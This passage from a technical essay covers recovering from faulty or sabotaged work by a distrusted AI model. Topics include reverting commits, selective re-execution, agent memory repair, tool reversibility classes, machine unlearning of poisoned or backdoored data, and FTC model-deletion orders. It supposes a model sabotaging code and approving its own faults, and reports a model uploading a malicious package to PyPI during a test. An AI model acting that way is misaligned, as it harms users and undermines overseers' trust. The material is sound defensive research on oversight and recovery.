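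Whether that is acceptable depends on which 160 they are. If they are a random selection of small mistakes, ordinary maintenance will find many of them, as it found 25 of the Minnesota group's. But a reviewer that is the same model as the author, or a close relative, may overlook the faults the author was prone to, and a model that sabotaged the code might also approve it. The lab should use a reviewer from a different family of models and test it beforehand on commits with known faults. People should still read every change that affects safeguards, build scripts or permissions, however small.

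Agents also make blanket removal easier, because a lab can have a trusted agent redo a reverted change within hours. For recent code that nobody has built on, it is probably better to revert everything from the distrusted model and start again than to spend weeks looking for the sound 80%. Reverting everything causes more trouble once people have built on the code. A new agent can rewrite S1 overnight, but if the new version reports answer times in different units, the programmer still has to find out why C has gone wrong. In such cases, the kernel's method of pairing each revert with a correct replacement is a better model. The replacement should keep the functions and units that C relies on, and the lab should run C's tests before switching.

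Labs can avoid some of this work if their agents keep commits small. The agent in the example put the length limit, the word counter and the change of unit into one commit. With three separate commits, the lab could have reverted the length limit alone, and C would have kept working.

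## Undoing changes to data, agent memory and the outside world

With git, an engineer can undo one old change to a program and keep later changes. Many labs protect their data only with snapshots, which are copies of everything at one moment. Restoring a snapshot from before a bad change also removes all the good work that came after it.

Suppose the lab in the example with eleven artifacts takes a snapshot every night. On a Monday it runs the faulty script, S1, to produce the cleaned dataset, D1. Over the next three weeks an engineer corrects 300 labels in D1 by hand, and a colleague adds 5,000 rows. If the lab goes back to Sunday's snapshot, it loses the corrections and the new rows. It can avoid this loss with selective re-execution, in which it goes back to the state before the bad step, leaves that step out, and repeats only the later steps that the bad step influenced.

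### How Retro repairs a computer

Retro, a system from 2010, does this for a Linux machine after a break-in. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, explain it with an attacker, Eve, who adds an account for herself to the file that lists a machine's users. The administrator, who hasn't noticed, later adds a legitimate user, Alice, to the same file, and Alice logs in. Restoring an old copy of the file would remove both accounts. Retro removes only Eve's:

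1. During normal use, Retro takes regular snapshots and logs what each program reads, writes and starts. The log forms an action history graph, which resembles a lineage graph but also stores the order of events and what each action received and returned.
2. Somebody notices the break-in and traces it to the attacker's first action.
3. Retro restores the user file from a snapshot older than Eve's change, and replaces her change in the graph with an action that does nothing.
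4. It then works through the later actions that touched the file, in their original order. It reruns the command that added Alice, because that command's input has changed.
5. Before rerunning anything else, it compares the action's new input with the logged one. Alice's login looked up only her own entry, which is the same as before, so Retro leaves the login alone.
6. If a rerun action produces different output, Retro moves on to whatever used that output, and it stops when nothing remains to check.

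Step 5 can keep the repair small. Kim and colleagues recorded a real attack on a machine they had left open as bait, in which the attacker changed the administrator's password. Comparing inputs cut the number of processes, functions and files that Retro had to repair from 724 to 7. In another test, the attacker had replaced the program that handles logins. Retro had to repair 880 items with or without the comparison, because every later login had run on the bad program.

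Rerunning a step can also cause new problems. The command that adds users gives each one the next free number, so rerunning it without Eve's account would have given Alice a different number, and Retro would have had to rerun her whole session. Kim and colleagues solved this by making Retro try the original number first.

Retro leaves some conflicts for a person to resolve, for example when the attacker and a legitimate user have both changed the same line of a file. It also can't replay the other side of a network connection, so the administrator can ignore the connection, tell Retro to resend the data, or redo the exchange by hand.

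Kim and colleagues tried Retro on ten attacks, and it repaired the machine every time. Six repairs needed no help. In two, the administrator only had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker. The other two required somebody to redo work by hand. One of these followed the attack that replaced the login program, and every affected user would have had to repeat a session. Kim and colleagues concede that this isn't practical on a real system, and suggest that the administrator might inspect the affected files instead.

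Retro has to log constantly. A website for submitting conference papers, under the load of the last half hour before a deadline, ran 35% slower and produced 4 GB of logs a day. Constantly compiling or serving small files led to slowdowns of 89% to 127% and 100 to 150 GB of logs a day. A spare processor core removed nearly all of the website's slowdown. A two-terabyte disk could hold more than a year of logs for the website, but only about two weeks for the busiest machines. Retro can't undo an action once it has deleted the logs from that time, so on those machines it couldn't undo a fault that stayed hidden as long as the xz backdoor.

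Retro also relies on the core of the operating system and the logs being uncompromised. It repairs only one machine, whereas research jobs often run on many. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, extends the method to attacks that spread between machines, but reports preliminary results from an early prototype.

### Repairing D1 and R1

One of Retro's ten tests resembles the case of D1. An attacker changed some records in a database, and a legitimate user then ran a script that updated other records. Retro restored the database file and reran the user's script without human help.

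For D1, the lab would write a fixed version of S1, run it on the raw data, D0, and then replay the 300 corrections and the 5,000 additions in order. The new D1 has more rows than the old one, because it includes the short answers that the original S1 dropped. If a correction was logged as "change the label in row 4,812", replaying it will now change the label on somebody else's answer, and no error message will appear. This is the same problem as Alice's user number. The lab can avoid it by giving every record a permanent ID and logging corrections by ID.

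Other steps need a decision. Suppose the engineer had also deleted 2,000 long answers because D1 seemed to contain too few short ones. A program can repeat that deletion, but the reason for it no longer applies now that the short answers are back, so the engineer has to decide whether deleting the long ones still makes sense.

The experimental result R1 used both S1 and the model M1. The lab can first run the sound version of S1 on R1's test data and compare the hashes of the old and new files. If the test data contained no short answers, the files will match, and the fault in S1 had no direct effect on R1. The lab still has to repeat the measurement once it has a sound M1, because the old M1 was trained on the faulty D1. The comparison is more useful for artifacts that depend on S1 only through files the fault didn't change, because the lab can clear those by rerunning one script.

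If a language model carried out a step and its input hasn't changed, it seems best to reuse the logged reply. Running the model again could change the output, and everything that depends on it would then need repair too.

### Compensating for steps that nobody can replay

Retro works on files, which a program can set back and rebuild. An agent may also have reserved machines or sent messages, and there the usual remedy is a compensating action, a new step that cancels the effect of an old one. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed the idea for databases. Some database jobs run for hours and lock the records they use, which blocks everybody else. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a job into a saga, a series of short steps T1 to T*n*, each with a compensating step, C1, C2 and so on. Other jobs can run in between. The database then guarantees one of two sequences.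 Either the whole job finishes,

T1, T2, …, T*n*

or it stops after some step *j* and the database cancels the finished steps, newest first:

T1, T2, …, T*j*, C*j*, …, C2, C1

Their example is a job that books seats on several flights. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings, the job adds one, and other customers then book six more, making 47. If the job then fails, restoring the old figure of 40 would erase the other customers' six bookings. The compensating step instead subtracts one, leaving 46.

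For a research agent, a saga might consist of reserving 64 processors, listing a dataset in the lab's catalogue and emailing the team. To cancel it, the lab's software would email a correction, mark the dataset as withdrawn and release the processors. The software should identify how to compensate for each step before the agent takes it, so that any step that can't be compensated for is found in advance.

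Compensating steps can fail, for instance because of a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version of the step, or having a programmer repair it while the saga waits, which does little harm because a waiting saga holds no locks. They also acknowledge that some actions cannot be fully undone. A missile cannot be called back once fired, and the best available compensation for a letter is a second letter that explains the mistake.

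The guarantee covers only the saga's own steps. Other jobs may have read its partial results and acted on them, and the compensating steps don't undo what those jobs did. If a colleague trained a model on the dataset before it was withdrawn, the lab needs its lineage graph to find out.

### Repairing an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions. If the agent that wrote S1 also saved the note "answers under 20 characters are noise", it may repeat the fault in its next script, even after the lab has removed S1. Deleting the note may not be enough either, because the agent could have based other notes and plans on it.

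Research on agent memory has paid little attention to undoing changes. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works and found that these focus more on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how to govern, recover or give it up. They call rollback the rarest capability and warn that information from a deleted record can survive in something the agent derived from it, such as a summary.

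Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a repair method that resembles Retro's. It starts from a failed session and a list of the memories that caused the failure, and has five stages:

1. The software builds a graph from the agent's logs, which links memories to the claims, plans, tool calls and answers that used them.
2. It follows the links forward from the faulty memories. Steps that merely came later don't count as affected.
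3. It keeps any affected claim, plan or memory that also has support from an unaffected source.
4. It plans the repair. It deletes the faulty memories, can quarantine memories derived from them, and picks out the affected steps that matter for the final answer.
5. It reruns those steps in their original order and produces a new answer.

The support check is lenient. If a travel plan sets a destination and a budget, one sound source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from a faulty memory.

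Wang and colleagues tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted four kinds of fault in these cases: false records, out-of-date records, records about the wrong user, and summaries that distorted their sources. Another 50 cases, adapted from the benchmark LongMemEval-V2, mostly had several false memories each. They compared doing nothing, which never worked, with five other methods. In the table, "failed again" is the share of repaired cases in which the agent went wrong again when given the same request with the repaired memory.

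| Method | Repaired, 150 cases | Failed again | Sound memories kept | Model calls | Repaired, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 | 6% |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 | 10% |
| Audit the memories and remove suspicious ones | 32.0% | 29.2% | 98.0% | 10.4 | 26% |
| Have a language model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 | 26% |
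| Trace causes through the log, without cleaning the memory | 60.7% | 34.1% | 99.7% | 4.7 | 54% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 | 68% |

The new method repaired the most cases in both sets, but many of the repairs didn't last. In the set of 150 cases, it repaired 128, but 34 of those failed again, leaving 94 lasting repairs. The language-model judge repaired 116, and 14 of those failed again, leaving 102. The new method did particularly badly with out-of-date records, where 78.1% of the repaired cases failed again. In the set of 50 harder cases, however, the new method made 32 lasting repairs and the judge made 12.

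Wang and colleagues also tried replaying nearly every step of the session instead of only those that mattered for the answer. By the same count, this produced 117 lasting repairs, the most of any version, but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7. The extra calls may not be worthwhile for a shopping assistant, but the broader replay is probably the better choice for a research agent whose notes will shape months of work.

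The benchmark provides less evidence about memories derived from faulty ones. The method examined 143 of them, found independent support for 141 and quarantined none, so most of the cleanup came from deleting the known bad memories. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the software received the list of faulty memories at the start, which a lab would have to work out for itself. The method can't undo what the agent has already done outside its own records, such as placing an order.

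### Grading actions by how well people can undo them

Checking whether an undo will work is easier before the agent acts. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five reversibility classes for agents' tools. They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software.

| Class | What recovery requires | Tools |
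|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | 333 |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, the authority to put it back, and no outsider who has seen the change | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible, as after a disclosure or permanent destruction | 115 |

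By this count, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible. But the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with the help of AI. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft, 67 were stricter and 6 were milder. A tool's class also depends on the circumstances. Overwriting a private file is restorable if the software saved the old version first, and may be irreversible if it didn't.

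Waghmare and Sufi then tested several kinds of undo. For text files, they let an agent's edit stand, sometimes added a later edit by somebody else, and tried to remove the agent's edit in three ways:

| Later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore it only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
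| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Each cell stands for four files, which all gave the same result. The cautious methods left the agent's edit in place whenever they couldn't remove it safely, so a person would have to remove it.

The same loss occurred in SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compared it with that state would have passed. A lab testing its recovery procedures should therefore include later work in the test and check that it survives.

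For single values, a conditional command worked better. Suppose an agent changed a setting from 5 to 7. The repair command sets it back to 5 only if it is still 7. If somebody has since changed it to 9, the command does nothing. In the tests, the command worked correctly in both cases.

Git's command for stepping back one commit usually undid the agent's commit correctly, but it too had exceptions. If a colleague had committed something afterwards, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. If the agent had committed during an unfinished merge of two branches, the command restored the files but lost git's record that a merge was under way.

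These tests used a handful of files chosen to expose problems, and no two people edited at the same time. They show ways an undo can fail, but not how often it would fail in a working lab.

### When a copy has left the lab

Restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The rule would have required approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. It would have added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. It would have caught the 11 additional attacks because it counts a visit to a web page as a possible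 leak.

Approval has to come before release because outsiders can copy something faster than it can be recalled. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI during a test. The package was available for about an hour, and in that time 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it.

Like a PyPI quarantine, taking down a published file doesn't remove the copies already on other people's machines or on mirror sites. Removing those depends on whoever holds them, and the publisher may know how many times the file was downloaded but not by whom. The publisher can announce which versions are bad and give their hashes, so that others can search for exact copies. It can also explain the fault, which helps people who have modified their copy, and offer a sound replacement. If the file exposed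 or stole a password, the owner has to change the password, since deleting the file won't make it secret again.

Each recipient then has to find the descendants of their own copy, using records that have their own gaps. Suppose the lab had released D1 and 40 groups had downloaded it. If each group independently has a 90% chance of acting on the notice, the chance that all 40 do so is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, and on average four groups will go on using the faulty data. The lab therefore can't honestly report that D1 is gone, though a recall can still be worthwhile if it reaches the groups whose work matters most.

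How much a lab can take back therefore depends on how it shared the artifact. If outsiders use M1 only through the lab's own servers, the lab can withdraw it from everyone at once, though they will still have the answers M1 already gave them. Once outsiders have downloaded the weights, the lab can only ask them to stop using M1.

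## Removing an artifact's influence from model weights

A lab that has spent months training M2 will probably want to repair it rather than withdraw it. M2 learned from D2, the dataset that the faulty model M1 generated. An engineer can identify bad lines in code or bad rows in a database, but no part of M2's weights corresponds to D2, because training adjusts nearly all of them a little at every step.

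Each step also starts from the weights that the previous step left behind. In the simplest form of training, the rule is

*w*(*t*+1) = *w*(*t*) − η · *g*(*w*(*t*), *b*(*t*))

Here *w*(*t*) is the weights before step *t*, *b*(*t*) is the batch of data in that step, and η is the step size. The gradient, *g*, is the direction in which the error on the batch rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. A bad batch changes the weights, which alters every later gradient, including those from clean data.

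A model with a single weight shows why nobody can simply subtract the bad step. Suppose that the weight starts at 0 and that each step moves it halfway towards the next number in the data:

| Training data | Weight after each step |
|---|---|
| 4, 10, 6 | 2, 6, 6 |
| 4, 6 | 2, 4 |

Suppose the 10 was a mistake. Its step moved the weight from 2 to 6, so subtracting that change of 4 from the final weight gives 2. Training without the 10 would have given 4, because the last step, on the number 6, would have moved the weight by 2 instead of leaving it unchanged.

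In a model with one weight, the correction that removes a record's influence can be worked out by hand. For deep networks, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that nobody has an efficient way to measure how one record affected the final weights. Training is also partly random, because software draws the batches in random order.

### What exact removal means for M2

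Because of this randomness, Bourtoule and colleagues define exact removal in terms of distributions of models rather than one particular set of weights. Removal is exact if the models that could result from training on the data and then removing it have the same distribution as the models that could result from training without it. For D2, the reference is therefore M2 trained on the human data, H1, either alone or with a sound replacement for D2.

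By this definition, nobody can confirm exact removal by examining the new weights, because runs on different data can give the same weights and repeating a run on the same data can change them. The evidence has to come from a record of how the lab made the new model.

### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

The simplest way to remove D2's influence exactly is to return to the last checkpoint before D2 entered training and repeat the rest without it. If the checkpoint comes after *c* of *T* steps, the lab repeats a fraction 1 − *c*/*T* of the training. Suppose M2 trained on H1 alone for 80,000 steps and then on H1 and D2 for another 20,000. With a checkpoint at step 80,000, the lab repeats 20% of the training. If it had shuffled the two datasets together from the start, it would repeat nearly everything.

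A few bad records scattered through the data can force a lab to repeat most of its training. With *n* bad records at random positions in a single pass through the data, the first appears on average after 1/(*n* + 1) of the training, so the lab repeats the remaining *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 50% for one record, 90% for nine and 99% for 99. If training makes ten passes through the data, every record appears in the first pass, so a single bad record means repeating 95% of the training on average.

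A checkpoint for this purpose needs to include any running averages of past gradients as well as the weights. Most training programs keep these averages and use them to adjust the next steps. If the lab combined clean weights with averages from a later point, some of D2's influence would come back.

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, showed that a lab can repeat a training run exactly, down to the last bit, if it prepares for this. During the original run, the software logs a 32-byte entry for each small batch, including the random seed, learning rate and step number. A separate list names the examples in each batch, in order. To remove some examples, the software returns to a clean checkpoint and repeats the logged steps, replacing each removed example with a zero-weight dummy so that the others keep their positions.

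Abdullah X tested this on the language model Pythia 2.8B. When a random 5% of the examples were removed, all 2,775,208,960 weights matched those from a separate run that had left out the same examples, as did the averages that guide training. On a smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X also tried packing the remaining examples together to close the gaps, which produced different weights in all four tests.

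"M2 without D2" can therefore mean more than one model, and the lab has to choose which one to aim for. Neither choice is more correct, but keeping the gaps lets a second team repeat the removal and compare hashes, which is normally impossible for a trained model. The method needs a fixed software environment, as well as the log and a clean checkpoint from the original run. The tests used a single graphics processor. If the examples to be removed are scattered through the run, the lab still has to repeat almost all of it.

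### Splitting the training data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost by limiting how far each record's influence can spread. They call their method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The lab divides its data into shards and puts each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, with no exchange between the models.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
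4. To answer a question, it runs all the models and takes a majority vote or averages their predictions.

To remove a record, the lab retrains only the model for that record's shard, starting from the checkpoint before the record's slice. With 20 shards, removing one bad record means repeating at most a twentieth of the full training. Slicing reduces the retraining further, by up to a third on average.

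The saving shrinks quickly when many bad records are scattered randomly across the shards. A shard avoids retraining only if all the bad records are in the other 19, which has a probability of 0.95^*K* for *K* records.

| Bad records | Chance that a given shard contains at least one | Shards to retrain, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 12.8 |
| 60 | 95% | 19.1 |
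| 100 | 99.4% | 19.9 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of removals is less than about three times the number of shards, or 60 here. More shards would help. With 1,000 shards, 100 scattered records would affect only about 95 shards, but each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data.

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing 8 records from a dataset of shopping purchases was 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything. Removing 18 photographs from a dataset of house numbers was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset of images in 1,000 categories, removing 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images whose correct label was among the system's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

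Starting each model from one already trained on public data made the loss much smaller. With ten shards, the same measure fell by less than one point on another set of images. With this approach, the guarantee covers only the data in the shards, so a fault in the public data would affect all ten models. SISA also seems poorly suited to large language models, because the lab would have to run 20 of them to produce each answer.

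### Grouping data by source

If 100 bad records all come from one agent, a lab that has kept that agent's output in one shard needs to retrain only one model instead of all 20. Bourtoule and colleagues propose something similar for personal data, with small shards for people who seem likely to ask for deletion.

The lab has to know each record's source before training starts. If it finds out afterwards, a lineage record will only show that nearly every shard is spoiled. The same applies to an ordinary model trained in one run. Putting the least trusted sources last keeps the clean checkpoint close to the end of training, as when M2 learns from H1 before D2. However, the order of the data can affect what the model learns. In the one-weight example, the last number counts for half of the result.

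Grouping also helps only when the faulty records fall into the same few shards. Sharding by agent would not help with the faulty cleaning script, S1, if the lab had run it on every agent's data. If a model trained on one shard generates training data for another, the second shard inherits the model's faults, even though the two shards share no records.

### What approximate unlearning aims for

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of repeating its training. Many methods look for weights that make the following quantity small:

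*L*(keep) − λ · *L*(forget)

*L* is the model's average error, "keep" is the data it should still know, and "forget" is the data to remove. The first term protects the model's other abilities, the second raises its error on the unwanted data, and λ balances the two. Some methods use only one of these terms. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted data.

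High error on the forgotten data doesn't show that its influence has been exactly removed. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that if the removed records are a random sample of clean ones, a model retrained without them should do about as well on them as the original model did. D2 consists of working programs, and M2 might have written many of them correctly without training on D2. Making M2 worse at these programs would damage it, and might not stop the bluffing it may have picked up through subliminal learning.

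### Testing whether the influence has gone

The usual check is a membership test, which uses a model's error on a record to predict whether that record was in its training data. A low error suggests that it was. The removal passes the test if predictions about the forgotten records are no better than chance.

Pawelczyk and colleagues used a stricter test. They poisoned a small part of a training set, trained a model on it, gave the unlearning method a complete list of the poisoned records, and checked whether the poison still had an effect. They tried eight methods on an image classifier and most of them on the language model GPT-2. Each method could use up to 10% of the computing used in the original training.

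No method removed every kind of poison. In one experiment, poisoning 750 of 50,000 images lowered the classifier's accuracy on new images:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Retrained without the poisoned images | 89.24% |
| Poisoned | 81.67% |
| After further training on clean images | 87.71% |
| After retraining only the last layers | 49.90% |
| After training to raise the error on the poisoned images | 10%, the same as guessing |

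Further training on clean data came close here, but it typically failed against poison that made the classifier mislabel particular images.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also added faint random noise to some inputs and kept a copy of the noise. Training on these inputs makes a model slightly more sensitive to that noise than to fresh noise. Most of the unlearning methods did well on a standard membership test, but the noise test showed that the poisoned inputs still influenced the models.

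Two reasons have been suggested and checked on simple models. Poisoned data moves the weights further than the same amount of ordinary data does, so a short repair doesn't bring them all the way back. It also moves them in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the change. If that holds for larger models, the lab needs to keep the poisoned data in quarantine, and not delete it, until the repair is finished.

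These models are small by current standards, but later work hasn't produced a generally reliable method. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for testing unlearning, includes experiments with mislabelled images and backdoors, and reports that success varies considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy with 2,500 poisoned images but not with 5,000.

Identifying the bad records matters as much as the method used to remove their influence. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. When only 80% of the manipulated records were known, even full retraining failed to remove the harm, because the new model learned from the other 20%. A method that weakens the weights most important for the known bad records removed one kind of backdoor with only 10% of them identified, probably because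 all the poisoned images shared a trigger. Pawelczyk and colleagues included the same method among the eight they tested, and it left other kinds of poison in place. If a lab's lineage graph has gaps, retraining therefore fully removes the influence of only those bad records the lab has found.

### Faults that return with further training

Further training can also undo unlearning. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia, used RMU to remove its knowledge of biology, and then trained it on biology again. It returned to its original level within 50 steps. A model that had never seen the articles classed as biology needed 325 steps, and one that had also never seen medicine, chemistry or environmental science needed 350. Because the RMU model relearned biology so much faster than these models, RMU had presumably suppressed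 most of the knowledge rather than removed it.

Further training can restore unlearned knowledge even when it isn't about the removed subject. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, compared nine unlearning methods on Qwen3.5, a current open model. The original model scored 83.2% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biological knowledge. The best method reduced the score to 44.1%, but ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised it back to 78.3%. If a lab unlearned D2 and a colleague then fine-tuned M2 for an unrelated purpose, the fault could return in the same way, so the lab would have to test M2 again after each round of training.

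The result of unlearning also depends on the order of the model's earlier training stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, a 2025 study, covers methods that use only gradients from the data to be forgotten. When models that had gone through the same training stages in different orders received the same unlearning, their loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% between orders. No method of this kind that ignores the order can match a retrained model in every case. An unlearning method that worked on one model may therefore fail on another that learned from the same data in a different order.

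In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update their own memory, tools or weights, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that proving a recovery worked takes more evidence than proving an attack did. One successful path proves that an attack works, but a recovery has to hold wherever the bad influence could become active again. They found little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens once a repaired system resumes learning. A failed test proves that some influence remains in M2, but passing tests covers only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Approximate unlearning seems useful for reducing harm while a lab retrains, but it is a weak basis for returning M2 to trusted use.

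### Models with removable parts

Removal is much easier if the lab has kept the suspect data's effect in a separate part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Normally all the experts train together on all the data.

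Shi and colleagues started with a model of 7 billion weights trained on public text. For each of seven further datasets, they copied its expert layers, froze everything else and trained only the copy and its entry in the router. The combined model has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active at a time. An engineer can withdraw a dataset by deleting its expert and router entry. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks was largely unaffected.

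The separation did little harm to performance. A four-expert version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model averaged 46.3 with the same compute, and 51.5 with all the data and twice the compute.

The removal is exact as long as the dataset affected only its own expert and router entry. An optional last step breaks this condition, because it tunes the whole router on public documents chosen to resemble the private datasets. Without that step, the full model's average falls from 52.4 to 51.3. That small drop seems worth accepting for a lab that expects to withdraw data. If the lab had trained M2 this way, with D2 in its own expert, it could remove D2 in seconds, but it would have to retrain that expert to remove only a few of D2's rows.

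LoRA adapters offer a cheaper version of the same idea. An adapter consists of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, for each frozen weight matrix *W*, so that the model uses

*W* + *BA*

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. If the lab trained only the adapter on D2, deleting the adapter restores the earlier model exactly. This no longer works once the lab has merged the adapter into *W* and trained the result further. Adapters may also be too small to learn from very large datasets.

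### Gradient routing

With gradient routing, a lab trains one model on all the data but controls which weights learn from which data. During training, the software blocks some of the gradients from selected data so that this data mainly changes a reserved part of the network, which the lab later deletes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They tested removal on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, where the unwanted data was stories about forests and trees, and then on a model with 0.7 billion weights.

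An advantage over filtering is that the reserved part also picks up related data that nobody has labelled. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in a network, that position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a later version of the method, using a model trained on English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text.

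In the Wikipedia experiment, this version reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer for biology. It needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. After the deletion, the model took 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as the strictly filtered model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds a small module to a model for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. The lab can switch each module on or off, so one training run replaces five separately filtered ones. To measure how much ability remains after a module is switched off, Roland and colleagues find the point in an ordinary model's training when it was equally good at the subject. In a test on children's stories, a typical removed topic scored 0.61, as if the model had done 61% of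 the usual training on it. A model never trained on the topic scored 0.65, because general language skill carries over.

When only half of the data was labeled, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects in a model with 800 million weights, while filtering and LoRA each scored 0.85. Several GRAM modules could also work together, whereas performance usually dropped when more than one adapter was active. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in tests on models with up to 5 billion weights.

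All these designs require a decision before training. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, works on a finished mixture-of-experts model. It copies the experts that activate much more often on the unwanted subject than on general text, trains the copies on that subject and the original experts on general data, and then deletes the copies. A light round of RMU follows, to remove remaining knowledge of the subject. The score on dangerous biology fell to 32.4%, compared with about 25% for guessing. After the same fine-tuning that undid most of RMU's effect, it rose only to 42.8%.

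| Design | Model | Cost | Result of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo (Shi and colleagues) | Version with four experts | 3.7 points below joint training with all the data and twice the computing, or 4.8 without the final router tuning | Exact, if the lab skips that tuning |
| Routing to reserved units (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 5% to 6% more computing | Relearning as slow as with strict filtering |
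| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | Up to 5 billion | At most 10% more active weights in the layers it extends | Close to filtering, and better with half the labels missing |
| REX (Jin and colleagues) | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Less than 3 points on a general knowledge test | 10.4-point rise after fine-tuning, against 34.2 for RMU |

Gradient routing and REX do not provide exact removal. In the 800-million-weight version of GRAM, half of the batches on a sensitive subject also update the shared weights. In Shilov and colleagues' version, unlabelled data trains the ordinary weights while the reserved ones are active, so each part adapts to the other. The traces this leaves may not matter if the aim is to make a subject hard to relearn. They could matter if M2 picked up a habit from D2, since poisoning experiments show that a small amount of data can be enough to cause one.

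The experiments also removed recognisable subjects, but a faulty agent's scripts may look just like everyone else's. If they do, the part of the model reserved for them would probably not absorb the unlabelled ones. Separate experts or adapters for each source look safer for data from research agents.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete whole models. In January 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition, which it also sold to other businesses.

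The final order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the "affected work product", which the FTC defined as any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum had mixed the users' faces with other data, and the words "in part" meant that a model was covered even if those faces were a small share of the data used to develop it. A lineage graph works the same way, since one tainted input is enough to taint whatever is derived from it.

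Later orders followed the same pattern. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC required the home security camera maker Ring to delete models derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. The 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over its use of face recognition in shops, also required the company to tell outside companies to delete the images they had received and anything they had developed from them.

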